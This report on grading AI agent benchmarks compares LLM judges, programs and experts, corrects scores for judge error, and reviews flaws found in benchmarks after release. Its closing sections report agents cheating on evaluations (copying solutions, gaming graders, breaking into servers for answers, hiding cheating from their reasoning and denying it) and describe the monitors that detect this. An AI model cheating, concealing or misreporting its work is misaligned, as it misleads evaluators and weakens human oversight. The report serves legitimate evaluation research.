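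The simplest method, grading with a single prompt that contained the whole rubric, worked best. Its error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline automated graders. It also did better than first having a model break the rubric into smaller, weighted criteria. Checking the items of a list one at a time showed no consistent advantage, though it may help small models or with very long lists.

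In the study by Dev and colleagues, a model split up an existing rubric, and a program set the weights with the help of artificial examples. Neither step added knowledge of the subject, whereas the loan officer's criterion adds the correct ratio. DAYJOB's judge also receives all of its expert-written criteria in one session, which is close to the method RAND recommends. The study is therefore better evidence against having a model split up criteria than against the advice that experts write many specific ones. The graders it tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also much older than the judges of the 2026 benchmarks.

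In several cases the single prompt was at least as accurate as non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The comparison came from a small pilot and doesn't show that a model can replace the experts. Dev and colleagues advise developers to compare an automated grader with domain experts before using it. For the loan memo, officers would have to grade a few dozen memos themselves and compare each verdict with the judge's. They should include some excellent memos, written by people if necessary, because they can't tell from bad memos alone whether the judge rejects good ones.

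## Judging whole runs of web and desktop agents

A rubric works well when an agent hands over a finished document. An agent that operates a web browser or desktop computer may leave only a changed setting or a shop order, and a grader may have to work out what happened from a long series of screenshots and clicks. Some benchmarks check the result of each task with a program written for it, while others have an LLM judge review the run. Researchers have tested both methods against human reviews of the same runs.

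### Programs and LLM judges compared with experts

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, made an early comparison of this kind for web agents. They collected 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks, with tasks such as shopping, posting on a forum and updating schedules in office software. Six experts reviewed the runs and recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating the same actions. A second expert also reviewed one set of runs and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

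The researchers then tested 12 LLM judges. The main measure was precision, the share of a judge's passes that were real successes. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, so about three in ten of its passes were false. Its recall, the share of real successes that it passed, was 83.1%.

The benchmarks' own programs made the opposite mistake, failing 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. Their precision was 83.8% and their recall 55.9%. In one task, a user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The program accepts only "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gives this answer in a full sentence fails.

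The judge overcounted successes and the programs undercounted them. For every 100 real successes, the judge passed about 119 runs (83.1/0.698), and the programs passed about 67 (55.9/0.838).

The table shows the success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, according to each kind of grader:

| Model used as the agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | WebArena's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
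| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL. Both automatic methods put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, although one was too generous and the other too strict.

Many of the mistakes came from believing the agent, as with the judges that Advani tested. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. Another user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

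### The arithmetic of grader error

A grader's effect on a score depends on two error rates. Let p be the agent's true success rate, s the share of true successes that the grader passes, and f the share of true failures that it passes. The successes contribute sp to the reported score and the failures contribute f(1 − p), so the reported score is

sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

Suppose a judge passes 85% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones. An agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 55%. If a new version succeeds 70% of the time, it scores 62.5%. The measured gain is 7.5 points instead of 10 because the judge shrinks every difference by a factor of 0.75, the difference between its two pass rates. A developer needs about 1.8 times as many runs to detect the gain as reliably as with a perfect judge.

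The same judge scores agents too high when their true success rate is below 40% and too low when it is above. At 40%, its two kinds of error cancel out. An agent that never succeeds still scores 10%, and one that always succeeds scores 85%.

The formula also helps explain the precision figures in AgentRewardBench. With these error rates, 93% of the judge's passes are correct when the agent succeeds 60% of the time, but only 68% are correct when it succeeds 20% of the time. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but a weaker agent fails more often, so there are more failures the judge can pass by mistake. Precision was below 70% partly because the agents of early 2025 failed so often. A judge's s and f are more useful to a developer than its precision, because precision changes whenever the agent improves.

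### Correcting a score with human labels

If the error rates are known, a developer can solve the formula for p:

p = (reported score − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

To estimate s and f, people grade a sample of runs that the judge has also graded. Suppose they grade 200 runs and find 120 successes and 80 failures. The judge passed 102 of the successes and 8 of the failures, so s is 0.85 and f is 0.10. The judge then grades another 1,000 runs and passes 55% of them. The corrected score is (0.55 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10), or 60%.

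The standard formula, which counts the uncertainty in s and f as well as in the 1,000 runs, gives this score a margin of error of about 7.4 points. Using only the 200 human grades would give a margin of 6.8 points, so adding the judge makes the estimate slightly less precise in this example. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they tested there was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat the same number of human labels alone, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

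Another correction, PPI++, makes better use of the labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes the method, which starts from the human success rate on the labelled runs. It raises this rate if the judge passed a larger share of the other runs than of the labelled ones, and lowers it if the judge passed a smaller share. The method gives this adjustment less weight if the judge is poor. In the example, PPI++ reduces the margin to about 5 points, a level that would otherwise take about 370 human grades. However, it generally needs new human labels for every agent.

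The older correction seems to avoid that expense, because once people have measured s and f, a developer can reuse them for later agents without more human grading.

### When a new agent makes new mistakes

Reusing s and f is safe only if the judge makes errors at the same rates with the new agent. Suppose the new version still succeeds 60% of the time but fails in less obvious ways, perhaps because it has learned to write more convincing reports. The judge now passes 25% of its failures instead of 10%, so the reported score rises from 55% to 61%. The correction still assumes 10% and gives 68%, an apparent gain of eight points when the true success rate hasn't changed. Even if the true rate had dropped to 55%, the corrected score would still rise to 64%.

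The correction makes the error larger because it divides by s − f. This divisor is small for a poor judge, so the error can grow a lot. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was truly 4.8 points better. A judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a margin of error that came nowhere near the true difference. The judge was far worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

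These were exam answers rather than agent runs, but the WebArena results suggest that the same problem occurs with agents. The judge overstated the GPT-4o agent's success rate by 8 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 19. Qwen2.5-VL had a lower true success rate than the GPT-4o agent but a higher reported one, so no single pair of error rates would fit both agents.

A developer therefore has to grade some runs of each new agent by hand. Fiedler recommends publishing s, f and their difference for each model, with margins of error, and making weaker claims when the rates differ. A shared correction can mislead even when the rates seem to match. In a second comparison, on mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally good and their error rates looked compatible, but the shared correction still produced a clear difference between them.

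### Judges on longer runs

LLM judges have improved since AgentRewardBench, but their accuracy still varies widely depending on which runs they judge. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people label 931 runs of phone agents. The best judge agreed with the final labels on 90.9% of the runs. It was also one of the simplest, receiving the instruction, the list of actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. Four of the judge models were 2.4 to 7 percentage points less accurate when they graded the runs from the last screenshot alone, so the final screen of a phone run contains most of the evidence but not all of it.

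Desktop runs are longer, and a mistake early on can be hard to see by the end. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) built 1,373 test cases from 166 hours of screen recordings. People wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings within a pair matches each instruction with a competent run that doesn't fulfil it. In one case, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon, then colours and exports it as requested. To grade this run correctly, a judge has to notice the wrong shape among its 115 steps.

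On the 528 hardest cases, the best judge reached 80.9%, averaged over valid and failed runs so that guessing would score 50%. The judges also differed in which way they erred. The last column of the table uses the formula to show the score each would give to an agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time:

| Judge | Valid runs passed | Failed runs rejected | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools for searching the run | 71.8% | 90.0% | 47% |
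| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, reading the run in one go | 93.8% | 61.5% | 72% |

The same agent could score 47% or 72%, depending only on the judge. This gap exaggerates the problem for ordinary use, because Lù and colleagues chose the hard cases by how often three other models misjudged them. On the remaining 683 cases, all three judges scored above 92%. The failures also came from people following a different instruction, and agents fail in other ways too. These judges' successors may do better.

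### Four labels for every step

Most of these tests check only whether the whole run succeeded. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to grade every step. The benchmark extends OSWorld, a widely used set of 369 desktop tasks in which programs check the finished files. OSWorld-Pro has 305 longer tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals, and 67,264 human labels. The labelling took more than 5,000 person-hours, or over 16 hours per task.

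Models wrote the tasks and split them into subgoals. People then discarded unclear or unsafe tasks and corrected the subgoals. They kept only tasks in which each subgoal depends on earlier ones, because a set of unrelated subgoals would be easier than one long piece of work. The average task has 9.2 subgoals and needs more than three applications.

The annotators' guidelines give a short example. An agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change its title to "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. These are four subgoals. When the agent clicks the New Slide button, the annotator answers four questions in order:

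1. Which subgoal is the agent working on? Here it is the second, adding a slide. If a step has nothing to do with any subgoal, the answer is none.
2. Is that subgoal feasible? The answer is no if something outside the agent's control prevents it, such as a missing file or a menu option that does not exist.
3. Did the step make progress? The answer is yes if the slide appears. Checking work that is already finished doesn't usually count.
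4. Did the step complete the subgoal? Only the step that first achieves it in full gets a yes.

If a subgoal is infeasible, the answers to the third and fourth questions must also be no.

An annotator labelled each run, and a more experienced reviewer labelled it independently before seeing the annotator's answers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.987 on the subgoal, 0.847 on feasibility, 0.869 on progress and 0.940 on completion. This is high for such detailed work, but both had detailed written rules, and the annotators had experience of labelling computer use.

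### Where the judge matched people and where it did not

The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort. It received the whole run in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests of this size, so the comparison leaves out other companies' models. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Wang and colleagues calculated F1 separately for "yes" and "no" answers and averaged the two, so a judge cannot do well by always giving the more common answer. The human scores come from comparing the annotators' answers with the reviewers' answers.

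| Question | People | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is it feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge also judged correctly whether a subgoal was complete by the end of the run in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for people. It graded the full set for about $250, or 82 cents per task. A model can replace most of the human work on this check.

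GPT-5.6 Sol's feasibility score is worse than it may look. People marked about 15% of steps as infeasible, so a judge that called every step feasible would score about 46. GPT-5.6 Sol marked only 5.1% of steps as infeasible, so it caught at most a third of those that people marked. More reasoning made it mark fewer steps as infeasible, down from 9.7% without any reasoning.

Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. An option may seem to be missing until someone opens the right submenu. If an agent adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug, judges could reasonably disagree about whether that is progress.

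This can explain only a small part of the gap, because the people faced the same ambiguities and still mostly agreed. The judge's instructions may matter more. The people had rules for awkward cases, such as when checking counts as progress and whether a home-made replacement for a missing file makes a subgoal feasible. The judge has to give the same answers, but its published prompt contains none of these rules. Giving the judge the full guidelines would be an easy way to test whether this matters.

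Feasibility may also be harder to judge from a recording than completion. A completed subgoal usually leaves visible evidence, such as a file with the right name. To decide that a subgoal was impossible, the judge has to know what would have happened if the agent had tried something else, but the screenshots show only what it tried.

### What the step labels add to a final score

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade new runs by 14 models. These are the results for five of them, counting only feasible subgoals in the first three columns of figures:

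| Model | Tasks with every subgoal completed | Subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps spent on each infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 | 80.7 |

Each model ran once, so the first column has a margin of error of about five points and the top four models are effectively tied. The other columns show clearer differences between them. Sonnet 5 needed twice as many steps per subgoal as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it spent about four times as long as Opus 5 on impossible subgoals. These differences matter to a company that pays for every step or has a customer waiting.

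A final score also doesn't show wasted steps in successful runs. Opus 5 completed every subgoal of one task but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. For failed runs, the labels can suggest what to fix. Only 39% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% of Opus 4.8's. Recordings show M3 repeatedly missing buttons, such as the one that closes a window, so its developers would know to work on clicking before planning.

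MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on the original OSWorld, only eight points below Claude's best result. On OSWorld-Pro, it trails Claude by almost 50 points. The new tasks are longer and include less familiar applications and versions of Linux, so they may reveal weaknesses that OSWorld's tasks did not. The two benchmarks also grade differently, which could explain some of the increase in the gap.

Some figures in the table are more reliable than others. The share of subgoals completed depends on what the judge does best. The share of useful clicks depends on its progress labels, which are much less accurate, so a gap of 50 points is probably real but a gap of five may not be. The first column has the same weakness as DAYJOB's strict pass rule, because one mistake about a subgoal can change the grade for the whole task. If the judge's mistakes about subgoals were spread at random, about 43% of tasks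 would contain at least one. But the mistakes probably cluster in difficult runs, and some won't change the grade because the run failed anyway.

### Why another benchmark reports 97% agreement

A month later, *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of phone agents, reported much better agreement. It used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge and compared its grades with people's on 100 runs. The judge and the people agreed on 95.7% of the individual criteria and 97.0% of the final grades. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.89 on the criteria and 0.94 on the final grades.

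The 130 tasks in iPrefBench leave out information on purpose. A user might say "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can find the restaurant in a record of the user's past activity, but it has to ask about the time and the number of guests. A typical task has about five grading criteria. Some test whether the agent did what was asked, and others test whether it made the right choices for this user.

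These criteria are easier to check. The judge receives the user's profile and the correct answers, for example a table for three at 7:30 p.m., and only has to compare them with the booking on the screen, much as a judge with the loan officer's rubric only has to find the right ratio in the memo. The runs are also shorter, averaging about 23 actions and never exceeding 50, whereas the labelled runs in OSWorld-Pro average 55 steps and go up to 149. Finally, no criterion requires the judge to decide whether something else would have been possible.

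The human check was also less thorough. Two people each graded a different half of the 100 runs, so we don't know how often they would have agreed with each other. The 97% may therefore be close to the best possible result or some way below it.

The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to decide whether a subgoal was complete, it was right 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.7% in iPrefBench. The model's 61.9 for feasibility is an F1 score and shouldn't be compared with a percentage of matching labels. A judge that called every step feasible would match people on about 85% of steps but find none of the infeasible ones. Current judges seem to be good at checking specific results against a known standard, but high agreement on such checks is weak evidence that they can assess how an agent worked.

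### Should a benchmark grade the steps or the result?

The main objection to grading steps is that an agent can find a good route that nobody foresaw. OSWorld-Pro reduces this risk by defining subgoals as results, such as a file with a certain name, and leaving the method open. But it assumes the subgoals have an order, since for each step annotators and judges may select only the subgoal the agent was last working on or the next one.

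In the presentation task, a careful person might first save the file under its new name, to protect the original, and then add the slide. This completes the fourth subgoal before the second, and the rules have no way to credit it at that step, even though the finished file would be perfect. Such cases may be rare, because Wang and colleagues removed tasks whose subgoals could come in any order and annotators could correct the sequence. They are most likely to involve agents that work differently from the models that wrote the lists. If a step score were also used as a training reward, which the researchers suggest as a future use, it could teach agents to avoid better methods.

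Grading only the result has at least three drawbacks. The first is that partial progress gets no credit, as in τ-bench. This matters more as tasks get longer, because fewer runs reach the end.

It also rewards luck. iPrefBench grades choices that only the user could settle, and separately counts how many of these the agent asked about. Kimi K3 asked about 15.9% of them but got 39.3% right. The two figures are averaged differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. The agent must have guessed some answers or accepted whatever the app had already filled in, which would produce a wrong booking for a user with different preferences. The benchmark's designers had tried to prevent lucky matches by choosing answers that differed from the app's defaults where possible.

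The most serious problem is that a grader can miss harm when the result is correct. In one AgentHorizon run, the agent completed the requested work but also published material the user never asked it to publish, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the run a success. Wang and colleagues point to an incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into another organisation's servers to get a test's answers. A program that checks only the answers would give such a run full marks.

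Step labels don't necessarily show whether an agent has done harm. In OSWorld-Pro, a step that deletes somebody's photographs and a step that opens the wrong menu could get the same labels, with no subgoal and no progress. A grader has to check for harm directly, and early judges did this very poorly. In AgentRewardBench, one version of the GPT-4o mini judge flagged 71% of the runs with side effects, but only 7% of its warnings were correct, so a person checking them would have read about 14 runs to find each real case. A program is more reliable where it can compare everything that should have stayed the same, as τ-bench does with its database, but nobody can list everything an agent must leave alone on a desktop computer or the open web.

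A judge's mistaken progress labels can change the ranking of agents if a benchmark adds them into its score, but a mistaken label wastes only a few minutes if a developer is using it to decide which recordings to watch. A benchmark can therefore base its score on the final result and a short list of required or forbidden actions, and leave the step labels for finding runs like the one in which Opus 5 was stuck for 59 steps and still passed.

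## Faults found in benchmarks after publication

Sierra took almost two years to correct τ-bench's answer keys, and SWE-bench Pro had been public for ten months when OpenAI judged about 30% of its tasks broken. Such late discoveries seem common. In a 2025 audit of ten benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found faults of task validity in seven, faults of outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in how all ten reported their results.

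### A checklist drawn from 17 benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues based their checklist on earlier reports of faults, their own experience of building benchmarks, and 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won awards at academic conferences. They then chose ten with public code from the 17, mainly for their popularity, and gave each one a point for every checklist item it met. They also ran experiments to measure how far some of the faults distorted scores.

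The checks for task validity concern the tools and the environment:

- Nothing from an earlier task should remain in the environment, and the agent should have no way to reach the correct answers.
- Developers should freeze the environment at release, because a task that depends on a live website can break whenever the site changes.
- Each task should come with a reference solution that a program can run automatically.
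- Developers should investigate odd results in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible. If agents pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

The checks for outcome validity depend on the type of grader:

- A grader that searches for text should accept other wordings of the right answer. It should reject a reply that puts "not" in front of the right words or lists every possible answer.
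- A person should review the tests that grade code, and developers should measure how much of the code those tests run.
- A correct final state should be complicated enough that an agent can't reach it with a trivial change.
- Developers who use an LLM judge should show that it is accurate, gives consistent verdicts and agrees with people.

The rest of the checklist covers reporting, such as whether developers publish their data, give margins of error and estimate the effect of faults they can't remove. None of the ten benchmarks met every item on reporting, and for eight of them the developers acknowledged no weaknesses in the design.

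### How far the faults moved the scores

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Tests cover too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Graders accept irrelevant additions and some empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| CVE-Bench | A check accepts signs of an attack that may not have worked | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

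In KernelBench, agents write kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The grader runs each kernel and a correct version on the same random data and compares the results. Only the numbers change between tests, not the data's size or arrangement in memory, so a kernel that works for only one size can pass. A re-examination of one earlier study's kernels put the resulting error in the score at 31 points, but it could be larger or smaller for other agents.

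WebArena's error looks small, and it raises agents' scores, whereas Lù and colleagues found that WebArena's programs gave agents lower scores than experts did. Both findings can be true, because a grader can accept a few wrong answers and reject many right ones. Correcting only the false passes would have moved WebArena's scores further below the experts' scores.

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web software. Besides the fault in the table, Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass another check through a connection that the test environment should have blocked. Blocking it lowered success rates by 10%. They noticed the problem because agents passed that check every time. Under the checklist, developers should investigate odd results like this.

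Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, or 28%. The broken tasks could therefore have lowered any agent's score on these 46 tasks by at most 28 percentage points, which is the figure in the table.

Even a low rate of false passes can change a ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch. As a result, 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong.

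CVE-Bench's developers released a corrected version in 2025, and Sierra released fixes to τ-bench in 2026. Older scores on any of these benchmarks still reflect the errors, so the difference between an old score and a new one may be partly due to the corrections.

### How Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark team's standard harness. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the model in Claude Code and examined its failures. The benchmark's team checked the findings over three days and published them in December 2025 as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

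The score rose in two steps:

- Changing the harness raised it from 42% to 78%, with the graders and tasks as they were.
- Correcting the grades raised it from 78% to 95%. The team accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks with faulty grading or unclear descriptions. It also removed one task because its data were no longer online.

The harness therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. Readers of Anthropic's account could easily think the grading faults mattered more, because it lists them first and mentions the harness at the end.

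This split depends on the order of the changes, because nobody published corrected grades for the run in the old harness. If that run contained the same eight rejected answers, its true score was about 60%, and the new harness added about 35 points. If it contained none, the new harness added more than 50 points. In both cases, the change of harness raised the score more than the grading corrections did.

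Why the harness mattered so much is unclear. Princeton's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives these scores with the original graders:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The benchmark's team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work with Claude Code. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Sonnet 4, which is older than the 4.5 models, also did better in Claude Code, which is weak evidence that tuning doesn't explain everything. But each model ran only once in each harness and a single task is worth about two points, so only the gap for Opus 4.5 is far too large to be luck. Running Opus 4.5 on the whole benchmark cost $87 in Claude Code and more than $150 in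 CORE-Agent.

The grading faults came from a sensible precaution. The benchmark's builders ran every paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall 19 times out of 20. By the usual formula, for three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, this range is

m ± 4.97s.

If the three runs give 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, the grader accepts anything from about 0.72 to 0.92. If all three give exactly the same number, s is zero and the range shrinks to a single point. An answer that differs only in the last decimal places then fails, like the 96.12 that Anthropic mentions.

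These faults had little effect on early scores because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks, and few agents got far enough to have a correct answer rejected. But Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by valid methods that the builders had not expected. The team concluded that automatic grading had been good enough for the first 80% of the benchmark, and that people had to check the rest.

The corrected score is biased upward, because the team describes regrading failures but doesn't mention checking for false passes, and reviewing only failures can only raise a score. The 95% also applies to just one agent. The other agents on the leaderboard still have their original grades, so comparing the 95% with Opus 4.1's 51% overstates how much better the newer model is.

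### METR's tasks with a stated target

Some of METR's tasks had a fault that favoured models that ignored instructions. According to Anthropic, the instructions told the agent to improve a result until it reached a certain score, but the grader required a higher score. Models that stopped at the stated target therefore failed, while those that kept going passed. Anthropic says its own Claude models lost credit because of this, so it had an interest in pointing out the fault.

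This grading error lowered the scores of models that follow instructions exactly, whereas a random error would have made the scores less precise. Running more trials would not have revealed it, so somebody had to compare the instruction with the grader.

In January 2026, METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, almost a third of the set in total (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that agents could easily pass by a shortcut. METR also added 73 tasks.

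The revision changed METR's estimates of the models' time horizons, the length of task they complete half the time. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and an early GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because estimates rose for newer models and fell for older ones, progress since 2023 looks faster, with time horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR added tasks at the same time and thinks they differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from repairing faults. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, which were very wide.

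### Dividing the grading between a program, a model and a person

CORE-Bench's graders were too strict about numbers, and loosening them by hand took several days for one agent. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, looked for a cheaper arrangement. They gave a data-analysis agent called LAMBDA 153 questions, each with a single number as its answer, and graded the replies in three layers:

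1. A program finds the part of the reply that shares the most words with the question and extracts the numbers from it. It accepts the reply if the number closest to the correct answer is within 2%.
2. If the program rejects a reply, an LLM judge reads the agent's whole output, works out which number the agent meant as its answer and accepts it if it is within 3%.
3. A person reviews all the tasks with the help of short excerpts and then the full record.

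The person found 72 correct answers. The table shows how many of them each method recognised and what score the agent would have received:

| Grading method | Correct answers recognised | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Program that takes the last number in the reply | 19 | 12% |
| Program that uses the question's words | 62 | 41% |
| The same program, then the LLM judge | 70 | 46% |
| Person | 72 | 47% |

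The same agent could therefore score 12% or 47%. Neither the programs nor the judge accepted a wrong answer in 70 passes, so the true share of false passes is probably below about 4%.

These figures suggest using the program first, then the judge, then a person. The program settles 62 tasks at almost no cost, and it can only extract numbers that appear in the reply, whereas a language model might invent one. The judge then reads 91 replies instead of 153 and finds eight correct answers that the program missed. A person who checks the remaining 83 rejections finds two more. The excerpts, of at most 100 characters, led to the right verdict on 89% of the tasks, but they were better for confirming wrong answers than right ones.

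The biggest improvement came from asking the agent to reply with only one number when the evaluation harness could not find a clear answer. LAMBDA usually ends a reply with suggestions for further analysis, which contain numbers of their own. Without this request, the judge recognised only 25 of the 72 correct answers. Repeating the original question as well made no difference, so the benefit came mostly from specifying the form of the answer. Zhu and colleagues' checklist also includes the advice to state the required format in the task.

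The study tested automatic grading under favourable conditions. Every task had one correct number, and a single person labelled the replies. That person knew the automatic grades when first reviewing the replies and used the same 3% tolerance as the judge. Two independent reviewers who had not seen the grades might have found more errors. The method would need changes to grade a loan memo or a web page, where there is no number to extract.

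### What counts as cheating

In all these cases, the agent tried to do the task, and the grader or the instruction was at fault. An agent can also get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. Zhu and colleagues, among others, have shown that perfect or near-perfect scores are possible this way on major benchmarks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent uses information it should not have, such as a published solution. Contamination of training data is different because it happens before the test begins. In grader gaming, the agent produces something that satisfies the grader but doesn't solve the problem.

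Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because of solution contamination, in which agents copied fixes from the projects' histories. A developer fixing a new bug has no future version to copy from, so scores obtained this way predict little about real work.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating more broadly, as any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not allow. The definition leaves out intent, which seems wise because models often described such actions as permitted when AISI asked about them, and some may really have misunderstood the rules.

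Whether an agent has cheated can also depend on rules the evaluator forgot to state. If a task doesn't prohibit searching the web, an agent that finds the answer there has arguably just been efficient. Its score is still misleading, because the evaluator wanted to know whether the agent could solve the problem itself.

### How evaluators detect it

A task's grader usually can't detect successful cheating, because it has wrongly marked the run as a pass, so evaluators have to examine the agent's trajectory. CAISI built a tool in which a language model searches the records of earlier tests for signs of cheating, and people then confirmed every successful case it reported. AISI uses a similar monitor, which labels both whole runs and single actions. Its staff tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many cases it misses.

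Both organisations warn that their tools miss some cases, so their counts are minimums. AISI's staff also read trajectories by hand before publishing any result on a model's capabilities, which slows their work. AISI notes that cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Asking the model whether it cheated takes much less effort but is unreliable. The models that AISI tested did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was not enough either, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

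*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks. A program can detect whether an agent has used one, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the run. The program recognises only the planted shortcuts, so a judge or a person must still catch any others.

### How often agents cheat

CAISI found few cases of successful shortcuts in its older records, which cover models up to GPT-5. On two of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 used a later version of the code, and o4-mini passed five with changes that would not have worked as real fixes. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, GPT-5 succeeded three times, and o3 once, by using solutions from the internet. Several models passed tasks in CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench without exploiting the vulnerability that the task was about.

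Models attempted shortcuts much more often than they succeeded. In each Cybench puzzle, the agent has to find a secret string. All 14 models in CAISI's analysis guessed at least once, and every guess was wrong. An evaluator who counts only inflated scores would miss these attempts, which may matter to a company that plans to give the same model access to its systems.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks and audited all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The paper contrasts this with the 0.3% that CAISI found in its Cybench records.

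The gap is partly due to CAISI's figure being a share of all runs, while the 37.1% is a share of passes. As a share of all runs, the latter is about 15%, still roughly 50 times CAISI's figure. The models were newer and the audits covered every run, which may explain some of the remaining gap, but differences in internet access and in what the auditors counted could also matter.

Kouremetis also tested whether instructions could stop the cheating. The strictest version listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. A warning is worth including because it is easy to add, but an evaluator can't rely on it to prevent cheating.

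The most recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that launched a public tracker in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports from the same test:

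| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
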